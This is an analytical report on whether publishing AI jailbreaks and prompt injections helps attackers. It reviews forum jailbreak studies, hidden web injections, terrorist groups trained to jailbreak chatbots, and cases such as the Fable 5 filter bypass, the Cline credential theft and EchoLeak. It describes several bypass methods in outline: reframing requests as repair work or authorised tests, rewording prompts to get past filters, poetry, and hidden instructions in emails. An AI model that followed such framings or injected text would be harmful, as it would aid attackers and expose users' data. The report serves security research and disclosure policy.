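In an April 2026 discussion among open-source maintainers on the oss-security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley, who handles flaw reports for several projects, described a flood of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find whatever a model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret while he fixed them. He also worried that companies might train their models on what researchers typed into them, and so pass a secret flaw on to other users.

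Bachmeyer (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed with the first point. He reasoned that a model that can find a flaw for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal, so flaws discovered by AI should be treated as already public. He also thought maintainers should assume that discussing a secret flaw with an online AI service breaks the embargo, and use only models running on their own computers.

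Dahlman (2026), replying in the same discussion, wanted to know how much the search had cost. He distinguished a flaw found with a small free model on a home computer from one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. He was less worried about training, since the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a model takes much longer. He also argued that giving up embargoes would not produce fixes any faster. AI has made it easier to report flaws but not equally easy to repair them, and each emergency announcement takes maintainers away from other repairs.

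Dahlman's distinction seems more useful. Bachmeyer's rule depends on people who use the same model asking it similar questions about the same code, which is likely for popular programs and cheap searches but much less likely for a search that few can afford. But prices fall, and an expensive search in April may be cheap by December, so the argument supports short embargoes better than long ones. Many people who find software flaws already work to fixed deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, gives vendors 90 days to issue a patch, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Neither side in the discussion had data on how often two people using AI find the same flaw, and the rediscovery rates from 2017 come from a time when people did most of the searching.

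### Applying the software record to language models

Publishing a jailbreak should lead to a rush of copying, as publishing a software flaw does. The rush depends on attackers who can use a method but could not find it themselves, and both fields have such attackers. A jailbreak is, if anything, easier to copy than a software flaw, because a reader can paste in a prompt but may need days to write an exploit.

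Hosted models should mostly avoid the long period of attacks that follows a software patch, because a changed filter protects every user at once and gives attackers no patch to download and study. Attackers can still test the new filter by sending it requests. Open-weight models resemble software that nobody updates.

Close variants of a jailbreak may survive a mitigation, so an attacker can often adjust the old jailbreak instead of developing a new one, much as somebody did with the Internet Explorer code. This makes C low in the work-averse model, which then predicts frequent small changes rather than one exploit that lasts two years. Allodi and colleagues say that their assumptions would need revision if defenders could detect every variant of an attack. A filter trained on a thousand imitations of one jailbreak, like those in the Rapid Response experiment, comes closer to that. It would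 make adjusting a jailbreak hard work again, and only then would an attacker have much reason to look for something new.

Software users move to a new version gradually, so an old exploit keeps some of its targets for years, whereas a company can replace a hosted model for everyone on the same day. If attackers respond to lost targets more than to new information, as Allodi and Massacci found, new jailbreaks should cluster after model releases and filter changes more than after papers are published. To test this, researchers would need to know when companies changed their filters, which companies seldom announce.

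Of the evidence from software, rediscovery rates are the hardest to apply to AI systems. It is usually clear when two people have found the same software flaw, because both reports lead to the same lines of code. There is no agreed way to tell whether two role-play prompts exploit the same weakness. The rediscovery rate for jailbreaks would therefore range from near zero under a narrow definition of "the same jailbreak" to very high under a broad one.

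Attacks on software and attacks on AI models differ most in how they are recorded. Mitra and Ransbotham could study attacks on 960 firms because a detection system at each firm recorded which known flaw an attacker was trying to use. Attempts to jailbreak a hosted model appear only in the logs of the company that runs it, where they are mixed with ordinary conversations and covered by user privacy protections. When someone jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no log.

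## Jailbreaks and injections recorded in real use

Most researchers studying what attackers use in practice have no access to company logs, so they have studied forums where people trade jailbreaks, conversations that users agreed to share, criminal message boards, and web pages with hidden instructions. One researcher interviewed former members of a terrorist group. To show that real attackers get techniques from published research, a record would need the date somebody first used a technique, the date a researcher published it, and some sign, almost always missing, that the user learned it from the publication.

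### Who wrote the jailbreaks of 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts found to have shared a jailbreak, nearly four fifths shared only one. But 28 accounts revised and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, posting an average of about nine each. The busiest account posted 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers. Its user discussed strategy with others and soon moved from targeting GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

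The study also grouped similarly worded prompts into 131 clusters, which it calls "communities". Most were tiny and short-lived. The 11 largest involved an average of 24 accounts each and lasted about 208 days. One of them contained the original "Do Anything Now" text and its near copies. The researchers first saw the original on 8 January 2023. A month later a second cluster appeared, with prompts that were about twice as long and combined several tactics.

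People clearly built on jailbreaks that others had posted, but it is less clear that the resulting jailbreaks were stronger. Shen and colleagues found that the newest clusters of prompts were not necessarily the most effective. Longer prompts succeeded slightly more often, but the correlation was 0.156, which could easily be chance with so few prompts.

Academic research can't have inspired much of this. Ten of the 11 large clusters had appeared by the end of May 2023, before Zou and colleagues published their automated attack that summer. Shen and colleagues report that laboratory methods for generating jailbreaks often start from prompts that hobbyists wrote. Hobbyists are still among the main producers and distributors of jailbreaks, according to *Blind Compliance*. Stricter disclosure rules for academics would therefore not have affected most of the jailbreaks publicly available in 2023.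 But the hobbyists were also publishing their attacks, and other hobbyists copied and extended them.

The study records when prompts were posted, so a prompt may have been in private use for some time before the researchers saw it. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found that its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Users who kept their jailbreaks more private would not appear in the study.

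### What happened when OpenAI blocked them

Shen and colleagues then tested five prompts from each large cluster and 129 from the smaller ones on three versions of GPT-3.5. The test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI restricted, from malware to legal advice.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Large clusters: average success | Large clusters: best prompt | Small clusters: average success | Small clusters: best prompt |
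|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The June version was barely harder to jailbreak than the March one. By November, OpenAI seems to have added a filter that recognised the prompts themselves. After some of them, the model would not add one and one. When the researchers asked their questions directly, the model answered about 42 per cent, since many were fairly mild. Adding a well-known jailbreak now made an answer much less likely.

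The widely shared prompts worked slightly better than the obscure ones before the change and worse after it. Three obscure prompts still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. The obscure group was larger, so it was more likely to include prompts that still worked, but its average success rate after the change was also higher. This suggests that popularity helped OpenAI find the prompts or made them worth blocking, as defenders of publication would expect. However, OpenAI did not act quickly, as one of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days.

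The new filter was also easy to get round. When the researchers used software to make small changes to the wording, the best prompt's success rate rose from 48 to as much as 86 per cent. They usually needed fewer than ten attempts to beat a blocked prompt's earlier score. A hobbyist could have regained much of the lost success without a new idea, so the filter gave people little reason to develop a stronger kind of attack.

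It is unclear from this study whether hobbyists did so, because the collection ended in December 2023, only weeks after the change. The study's main sign that updates prompted more elaborate attacks is that prompts grew longer during the year, with peaks in June, September and November, all months in which OpenAI updated ChatGPT. But the June update blocked almost nothing, so it is hard to see why people would have needed longer prompts to get past it. The last prompt in the original "Do Anything Now" cluster dates from 11 October, nearly four weeks before the November version. Shen and colleagues suggest that earlier patches had made the cluster's prompts less effective, though people may just have moved on to newer ones.

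### Later records of ordinary users

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, about a quarter of the sample (168 men and 60 women) reported trying a jailbreak. They wanted to explore the chatbot's boundaries, to amuse themselves, or to get information it had refused to give. One was writing a book with a gory scene. Most people who try a jailbreak are not planning a crime, so a rise in attempts could reflect more curiosity and no increase in misuse.

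*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines what users typed to AI systems rather than what they posted online. It combines six public collections containing 2.2 million conversations, including some from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Jailbreaks barely differed from ordinary conversations on 12 measures, such as vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses. In the one collection that covered a long enough period, the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time. The paper concludes that there is a practical limit to how complex ordinary people's jailbreaks get, and that the popular picture of an escalating arms race is wrong.

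That is not strong evidence against escalation, because the study did not measure jailbreaks well. It classed a conversation as a successful jailbreak when software rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic. A polite request for malware or the quizmaster scene from the first section could therefore count as a normal conversation, while an obscene joke that the model answered in kind could count as a successful jailbreak. The study also measured the complexity of the text rather than the work behind it, so a short sentence that took a month to find would score as simple.

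Creo and colleagues also report that the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which they attribute to safer models. But Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. The newer model was probably more polite in general but not much harder to jailbreak.

Creo and colleagues found no arms race, but they warn that academic disclosure could start one if researchers publish attacks more sophisticated than laypeople would invent and laypeople copy them. They did not test this. Some of the conversations in their data have dates, so someone could search them for the distinctive wording of published jailbreaks and check whether it appears before publication or only afterward.

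*PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across platforms and found that 42.9 per cent appeared first on Discord. A jailbreak found in a code repository may already have been revised for weeks in a chat room, so the date it appeared there is weak evidence of when people began to use it. Jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, those from Reddit 2.1 per cent and those from GitHub, where programmers share code, 1.3 per cent. These rates are far below those that forum prompts achieved against GPT-3.5 in early 2023, although the tests and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

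Another source of dates is JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on how well jailbreaks worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses those votes to show individual jailbreaks becoming popular and then being replaced by others. Because the votes only record which prompts visitors liked, the researchers had to simulate which ones people would have used. They assumed that novices choose prompts with many votes and experienced users choose those gaining votes fastest. The resulting history is useful for testing whether a filter can keep up with changing jailbreaks, but it can't show why anyone moved from one to the next.

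### Criminal forums and paid services

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how criminals adopt AI, using more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They found a lot of interest in generative AI but little disruption. Experienced criminals used it for routine programming, instead of looking things up or pasting code from elsewhere. Beginners had little use for it because ready-made attack scripts were easier. The largest effects were in activities that criminals had already automated, such as search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams.

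Some sellers offer "dark AI", meaning jailbroken models for criminal use. Hughes and colleagues think people have exaggerated its importance as a way to learn hacking, because newcomers learn mainly from other forum members and value the social contact as much as the knowledge. They found that most adoption was of mainstream products rather than tools built for crime, and saw encouraging signs that those products' safeguards were limiting some misuse.

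They add that new kinds of exploit rarely if ever originate in the criminal underground. Academics, security companies and governments develop most of them, and criminals adapt what already exists. Critics of publication could cite this reliance on others' work, but much of the research on attacking language models has been freely available for years, and these criminals still mostly prefer old scripts, like the work-averse attacker in the previous section.

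These findings apply to criminals who use forums. Hughes and colleagues left out state agencies and serious organised crime, which have more money and skill. Their study also describes early adoption. In April 2026, a month after it appeared, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model could find software flaws so quickly, according to The Indian Express. A jailbreak for such a model would be worth more to a criminal than a jailbreak for a chatbot that tidies up code.

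There is some evidence that paid services reuse public jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services built on commercial models, and they saw users of public websites packaging a prompt with a model as a product. Customers do not need to know how the jailbreak works, so a seller who copies a public prompt can make it available to many people who never read the original post.

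Private sales are harder to document. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel paid well. The warning describes an incentive but gives no evidence of how often such sales happen. A forum study would probably miss them, since a buyer who pays for secrecy has no reason to discuss the purchase.

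Criminals can also avoid refusals by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. The Indian Express describes a new tool that makes this easy. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that the job had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. The tool is an example of a published method becoming easier to use. A decline in jailbreaks of ChatGPT or Claude would be hard to interpret, because people might have given up or switched to a model that no longer refuses.

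### Instructions hidden on the web

Prompt injections on public web pages are easier for outsiders to study because anyone can search the pages. Google searched Common Crawl, a web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Its researchers looked for well-known injection phrases, had a language model judge the purpose of each suspicious text, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, and many came from papers, blog posts and articles that quote injections to explain them.

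The real attempts included pranks, requests for AI systems to go away or to summarise a page in a certain way, and efforts to make an assistant recommend a business. A few tried to steal data, and others told the assistant to delete the user's files. Google's researchers thought most of these were experiments or jokes by individual website owners and unlikely to work. The number in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute figures, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

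Google's researchers also looked for web pages in early 2026 that used the kind of prompts security researchers had published in 2025 for stealing data through AI assistants. They did not find significant numbers and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted the research on a large scale. This is the most direct evidence here on whether published research reaches attackers, because the team started with methods of known date and looked for them in real attacks, which few other studies have done.

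The test is still limited because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login. It also contains no private emails or shared documents, where an attacker seeking one company's data would be more likely to hide an injection. A few months may also be too short for criminals to adopt new research. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI assistants can now do more on a user's behalf and attackers can automate their work.

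Unit 42, the research team at the American security company Palo Alto Networks, is more worried by similar material. In its customer and web data, it found 22 techniques for building injections, and it concluded that criminals are already using injections in attacks. Of the injections, 28.6 per cent were meant only to make the AI produce irrelevant text, while 14.2 per cent were meant to destroy data. More than a third fell into categories that the team rated high or critical.

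Palo Alto Networks bases those ratings on what an injection is meant to do, not on whether it could succeed. It rates a personal website as critical if a hidden line tells AI systems to delete their databases. Google found similar pages but considered them simple and unlikely to work. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about how serious these pages are, rather than about what is on the web. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against these attacks, and it doesn't report how many it found in total or how the number has changed over time.

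The most serious example Palo Alto Networks reported dates from December 2025. A page selling military-style glasses contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve a fraudulent advertisement. Labels in the page's code named the method each attempt used. These methods may have come from published research, but the page doesn't show their source. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an advertisement checker in real use.

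Most of the injections were much cruder. About 85 per cent relied on what the company calls social engineering, such as claiming special authority or giving the model a new persona. Some used versions of "Do Anything Now", a prompt that had been public for roughly three years. Here the technique can be dated against its publication, and its reuse is clear evidence of copying. It also suggests that people can keep copying a jailbreak long after it has stopped working well on the leading chatbots, perhaps because a website owner loses nothing by trying an old prompt.

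Copied injections may be over-represented, however, because investigators search for wording they already know. Forcepoint, another security company, found the ten examples in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* by searching for four familiar phrases. That search would have missed a new kind of injection that avoided those phrases. Google began with a similar list and acknowledges that it may have missed unusual injections. The injections found are unsophisticated partly because of how investigators searched for them.

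Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared templates are a sign that attacks are spreading. To show that attacks are also getting stronger, researchers would need to see the templates change after AI companies blocked them, and then test the new versions against the old.

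Publishing examples of injections also carries a small risk that an AI assistant will read the article and follow them. Palo Alto Networks put a notice at the top of its report asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to act on them.

### What developers see and choose to report

Developers are in the best position to find out how real offenders get past their safeguards, because they can read suspicious conversations in full. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's monitoring uncovered a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had got past Claude's safeguards and used it to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The case confirms that skilled attackers use commercial models. It is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing attacks, because knowing that attackers got past a safeguard doesn't show whether they learned how from a paper,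 a forum or their own attempts.

Reports of this kind include only attackers whom the company both caught and decided to write about. Experts told The Indian Express that companies struggle to monitor so much activity and are reluctant to shut out legitimate users. Attackers with quiet, reliable jailbreaks are the least likely to be caught, so developers' reports probably overrepresent clumsy attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that developers might also avoid documenting risks for fear that the records could later help someone prove negligence in court. A company that does describe a successful jailbreak has good reason to omit the wording, but outsiders need the wording to match the jailbreak to a published one.

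What AI companies find depends on what they look for. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, argues that AI laboratories concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and models that act on their own, and give too little attention to terrorists. Yet staff at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that extremists on the messaging app Telegram share prompts, plan together how to get the answers they want from chatbots, and split the cost of subscriptions.

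### Jailbreak lessons in Boko Haram

The most detailed account of jailbreaking by a terrorist group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-east Nigeria, for her report *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

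Former members of one faction said that foreign operatives came to their camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that one session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters, and that the trainers supplied laptops and explained how to write prompts and jailbreak chatbots. The rival faction received training through other contacts. Both factions set up special units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users tried to work around the refusal, asked the trainers for help, or changed accounts.

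ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". She did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities or whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards. Some questions did not need a jailbreak. ASIS International describes fighters asking how to get motorcycles across the trenches around a base, and a chatbot might well answer that question because it also has harmless uses, such as stunt riding. Other accounts concerned explosives and attack planning, which safeguards are supposed to block.

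The evidence comes from former members' memories, and nobody has published the chatbot conversations. Ordinary fighters mostly had no direct access to the tools, so some interviewees may have been repeating what commanders told them. The interviewees also had little reason to know where the trainers had learned to jailbreak. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* dates Islamic State's training to 2023 onwards. That year, public websites had jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4 more than 95 per cent of the time, so the trainers could easily have copied them. But Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, relaying a New York Times report, mentions dangerous requests disguised as legitimate projects, a trick people can think of without reading published jailbreaks.

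The group's members became better at getting answers by taking lessons, sharing methods and keeping spare accounts, and the interviews give no sign that they had to invent a stronger jailbreak. If the trainers started from public prompts, one person who could read them was enough to supply the method and teach it, and withdrawing the original post afterwards would have made no difference to the people in the camp.

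Former members said they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. If the companies behind these tools could identify the accounts and still had the conversations, they could compare the prompts with jailbreaks that were public at the time. They could also see whether the group changed its methods after a refusal, and whether the change followed a new publication or another lesson from the trainers.

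## Cases traced from disclosure to aftermath

Researchers, companies and reporters have dated each step of some attacks, from discovery to repair and any later use. These dates can rule out some explanations, since an attack that began in January can't have come from an article published in February, but they can't prove that a later attack would never have happened without the publication.

### Claude Fable 5: a private report and an export ban

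Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, because it considered the model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the filters to refuse many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

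Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past the filters. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reported flaws, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in the code but did so when they presented the job as repair work. They then turned its answers by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to find a program's flaws.

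Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on an unrelated call with White House officials. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to him the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

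On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the call came at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model without a licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

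Each side gave a different account of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had not mentioned on 12 June. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

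David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. He also said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

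Anthropic and the administration disagreed partly because they were assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what Amazon's researchers had obtained, which people could already get from other models. The administration looked at what the filters were meant to block, and seems to have taken one failure as a sign that the rest could get out. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Judging by Anthropic's and Moussouris's descriptions, Amazon's researchers did not reach the abilities that set Mythos apart. But Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

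The government has said less about its reasons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence without explaining which intelligence uses the models made possible. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

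The administration had other quarrels with Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier, it had threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic says it cut off that access when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The Pentagon had separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that earlier clashes had anything to do with the order. The dates are consistent with the jailbreak having caused the ban, but also with officials having used it as an opportunity to do something they already wanted to do.

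Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the company also promised to report security risks and malicious activity to the government, which kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic began work on a shared severity scale for jailbreaks and opened a reporting programme.

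Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter blocks more harmless programming requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the model now also refused basic questions in biology. The filter probably had little effect on attackers, because Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The technique stopped working on Fable 5, but someone who wanted those flaws could still get them, so they had no reason to develop a better jailbreak.

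Anthropic and Moussouris both described the technique publicly before Anthropic announced a repair. That would normally give attackers time to copy it, but nobody could because Fable 5 was offline. The case therefore can't show whether publication spreads attacks or makes them stronger. None of these accounts describes a criminal using the technique or building on it. The escalation they document was political, and it began with a private report rather than a publication.

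The ban may still affect what researchers and companies do with later findings. A private report usually carries little risk for the developer, but after a partner passed this one on, Anthropic could not sell its best model for 18 days. Companies could respond by fixing flaws faster or by limiting who can test their models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new model releases.

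A similar finding two months earlier had no such consequences. The Indian Express reports that in April 2026 the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by telling it the attack was an authorised test. LayerX informed Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later when the newspaper described it. Closing it might have stopped companies from testing their own defences as well as stopping some criminals. Like Amazon's researchers, LayerX had found that a model can't easily tell a defender's request from an attacker's. The government must have responded differently largely because of the model involved and the politics around it.

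### Pliny the Liberator's withheld jailbreak

Pliny the Liberator is the online name of a jailbreaker who usually publishes what he finds, often soon after a model comes out. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) discussed an early jailbreak of Fable 5, and a reader linked to one of Pliny's posts as the official source. At the end of June, Anthropic believed that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor and that nobody had yet found a universal one. On 24 July, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would not release it.

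The claim is unconfirmed but plausible. The government testers Davies describes broke every system they tried, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks in its models. FAR.AI didn't find one for the best-defended models, but it tried only static attacks, so the claim could still be true. Pliny's reputation depends on breaking models, so he has practice at it but also a reason to exaggerate.

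He could prove the claim without publishing the method. A government tester could try it and report only whether it worked. He could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the text that can't be turned back into it. If he released the prompt later, anyone could compute its hash and confirm that he had the prompt in July.

That would also make the case more useful as evidence. A withheld jailbreak is a rare chance to measure how long others take to find the same one, a figure most arguments about rediscovery lack. But if another researcher publishes a universal jailbreak in December, outsiders can't tell whether it is the same one until they can compare the two.

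Pliny's announcement was a small disclosure, because attackers learned from it that a universal jailbreak might exist, which can be enough to make a difficult search seem worthwhile. If Pliny also sent the method to the developer, the developer could fix the flaw, and that search might then fail. If he shared the method with nobody, the announcement gave attackers some encouragement without giving the developer anything it could use.

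### Jailbreaks in verse

The Italian researchers who used poetry to get past AI systems' safeguards published their first results in November 2025, in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They withheld the poems that worked and printed a harmless imitation to show the style. The hand-written poems succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average across 25 models. The team later increased the number of models to 31, the figure The Indian Express reported.

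Withholding the poems protected very little, because the title reveals the idea and a chatbot can write the verse. When the researchers had a model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into poems, these succeeded about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the same requests in prose. This suggests that someone who knew only that verse works could get much of the benefit by having software write it. The hand-written poems succeeded 19 percentage points more often, but they made different requests, so better writing may explain only part of the gap.

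Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that poetry is one of many styles that work. If so, developers gain little by blocking only verse, and no particular poem is much use to attackers. Both can make more use of the finding that safeguards trained mostly on plain requests do badly on unusual ones. That supports publishing the result without the examples, though readers could probably have written their own.

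*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, published by members of the same team in January 2026, extended the method by hiding requests in the structure of a story. It reported an average success rate of 71 per cent on 26 models. This is higher than the rate for poems, but the models and requests were different, so it isn't clear that the stories are a stronger attack. The researchers also already knew the method, so they could have extended it without publishing the first paper. A better test of escalation would be whether other people who learned about the poems from that paper built an attack that still worked after developers had trained their models to resist verse. The Indian Express doesn't describe any crime in which someone used a poem.

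### Cline: an attack that began with a researcher's test

Cline is a widely used programming assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI model to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on the project's public page. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that instructions hidden in a report could make this model run commands. An attacker could then go on to obtain the credentials that the developers used to publish new versions of Cline.

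Khan says he reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, wrote again several times and got no useful answer. He published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable system within about half an hour. On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that is not itself malicious, on users' computers without asking them. People downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

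The attack came eight days after Khan's article, but if his account is right, the thief learned the method from his work, probably before he published the article. Khan had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's project in a public repository, and he says another person found the test there and used it against Cline. He also found failures in Cline's build records from around the end of January, which suggest that somebody had already tried the attack by then.

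According to Cline, the exposed credential still worked after the repair because the company had deleted the wrong one when it set out to replace its credentials after Khan published. Publishing the article got the hole closed within the hour, after more than five weeks of private messages had achieved nothing. Without the article, the hole would presumably have stayed open longer, and the thief might have done more than install an unwanted program.

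The thief apparently used Khan's method with little change, so this is a case of diffusion, and the clearest one here of an attacker learning from a researcher. Critics of publication can fairly cite it, but stricter rules about when to publish an article would not have prevented the theft. Khan could have prevented it by running his tests in private, and Cline could have made the public tests harmless by answering him in January. A public test repository can disclose an attack just as a blog post does, even if its owner expects nobody to see it.

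The investigators could reconstruct all this because programming projects keep public, dated records of reports, builds and releases. If the same thief had copied a jailbreak from a researcher's test page, outsiders would probably never have learned where the jailbreak came from.

### EchoLeak: a repair before publication

Aim Labs, a security company's research team, found a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. It named the flaw EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot something that led it to read the email, Copilot could follow the instructions and send private data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

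Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim Labs published an account on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Supporters of coordinated disclosure recommend this order of report, repair and publication, but the repair took months, during which an attacker who had found the flaw independently could have used it.

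We would expect no known attacks afterwards if the repair worked, so their absence is little evidence about the effect of publishing an attack that still works. Microsoft's statement also depends on its own records, which outsiders can't check, and a company may not recognise every data theft by an assistant that routinely and legitimately reads private documents.

Researchers did find related flaws. In October 2025 Adam Logue described a way to get data out of the same product by having it draw a diagram with a hidden link. In January 2026 the security company Varonis described an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began with one click on a link. Microsoft had fixed both flaws before the details were published. Both attacks show that fixing EchoLeak left the wider weakness in place, as one would expect from David C's account of prompt injection. Neither was stronger than EchoLeak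 in every respect, since both needed a click, which EchoLeak did not.

It is unclear how much these attacks drew on EchoLeak. Researchers had been using links and images to get data out of chatbots since 2023, and Aim Labs built on that work. Logue and Varonis might have found the flaws they reported from the older literature alone. Google's search of public web pages found little sign that criminals had adopted published data-stealing injections, but it would have missed any sent by email, as EchoLeak's were.

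### Disclosures that led to nothing

These cases are a poor sample of disclosures. Fable 5 is well documented because a government shut it down, and Cline because somebody attacked its users. If an attack appears in a paper, works for a month and then fails without being misused, reporters have little reason to trace its history. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic gave only one sentence to the other potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 that people had sent it, which it judged harmless or minor.

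The distortion can be large. Suppose researchers disclose 1,000 attacks and criminals use 10 of them. Reporters and investigators write up 8 of those 10, but only 20 of the other 990. A reader who collects the 28 published histories will find that criminals used 29 per cent of the disclosed attacks, when the true share is 1 per cent.

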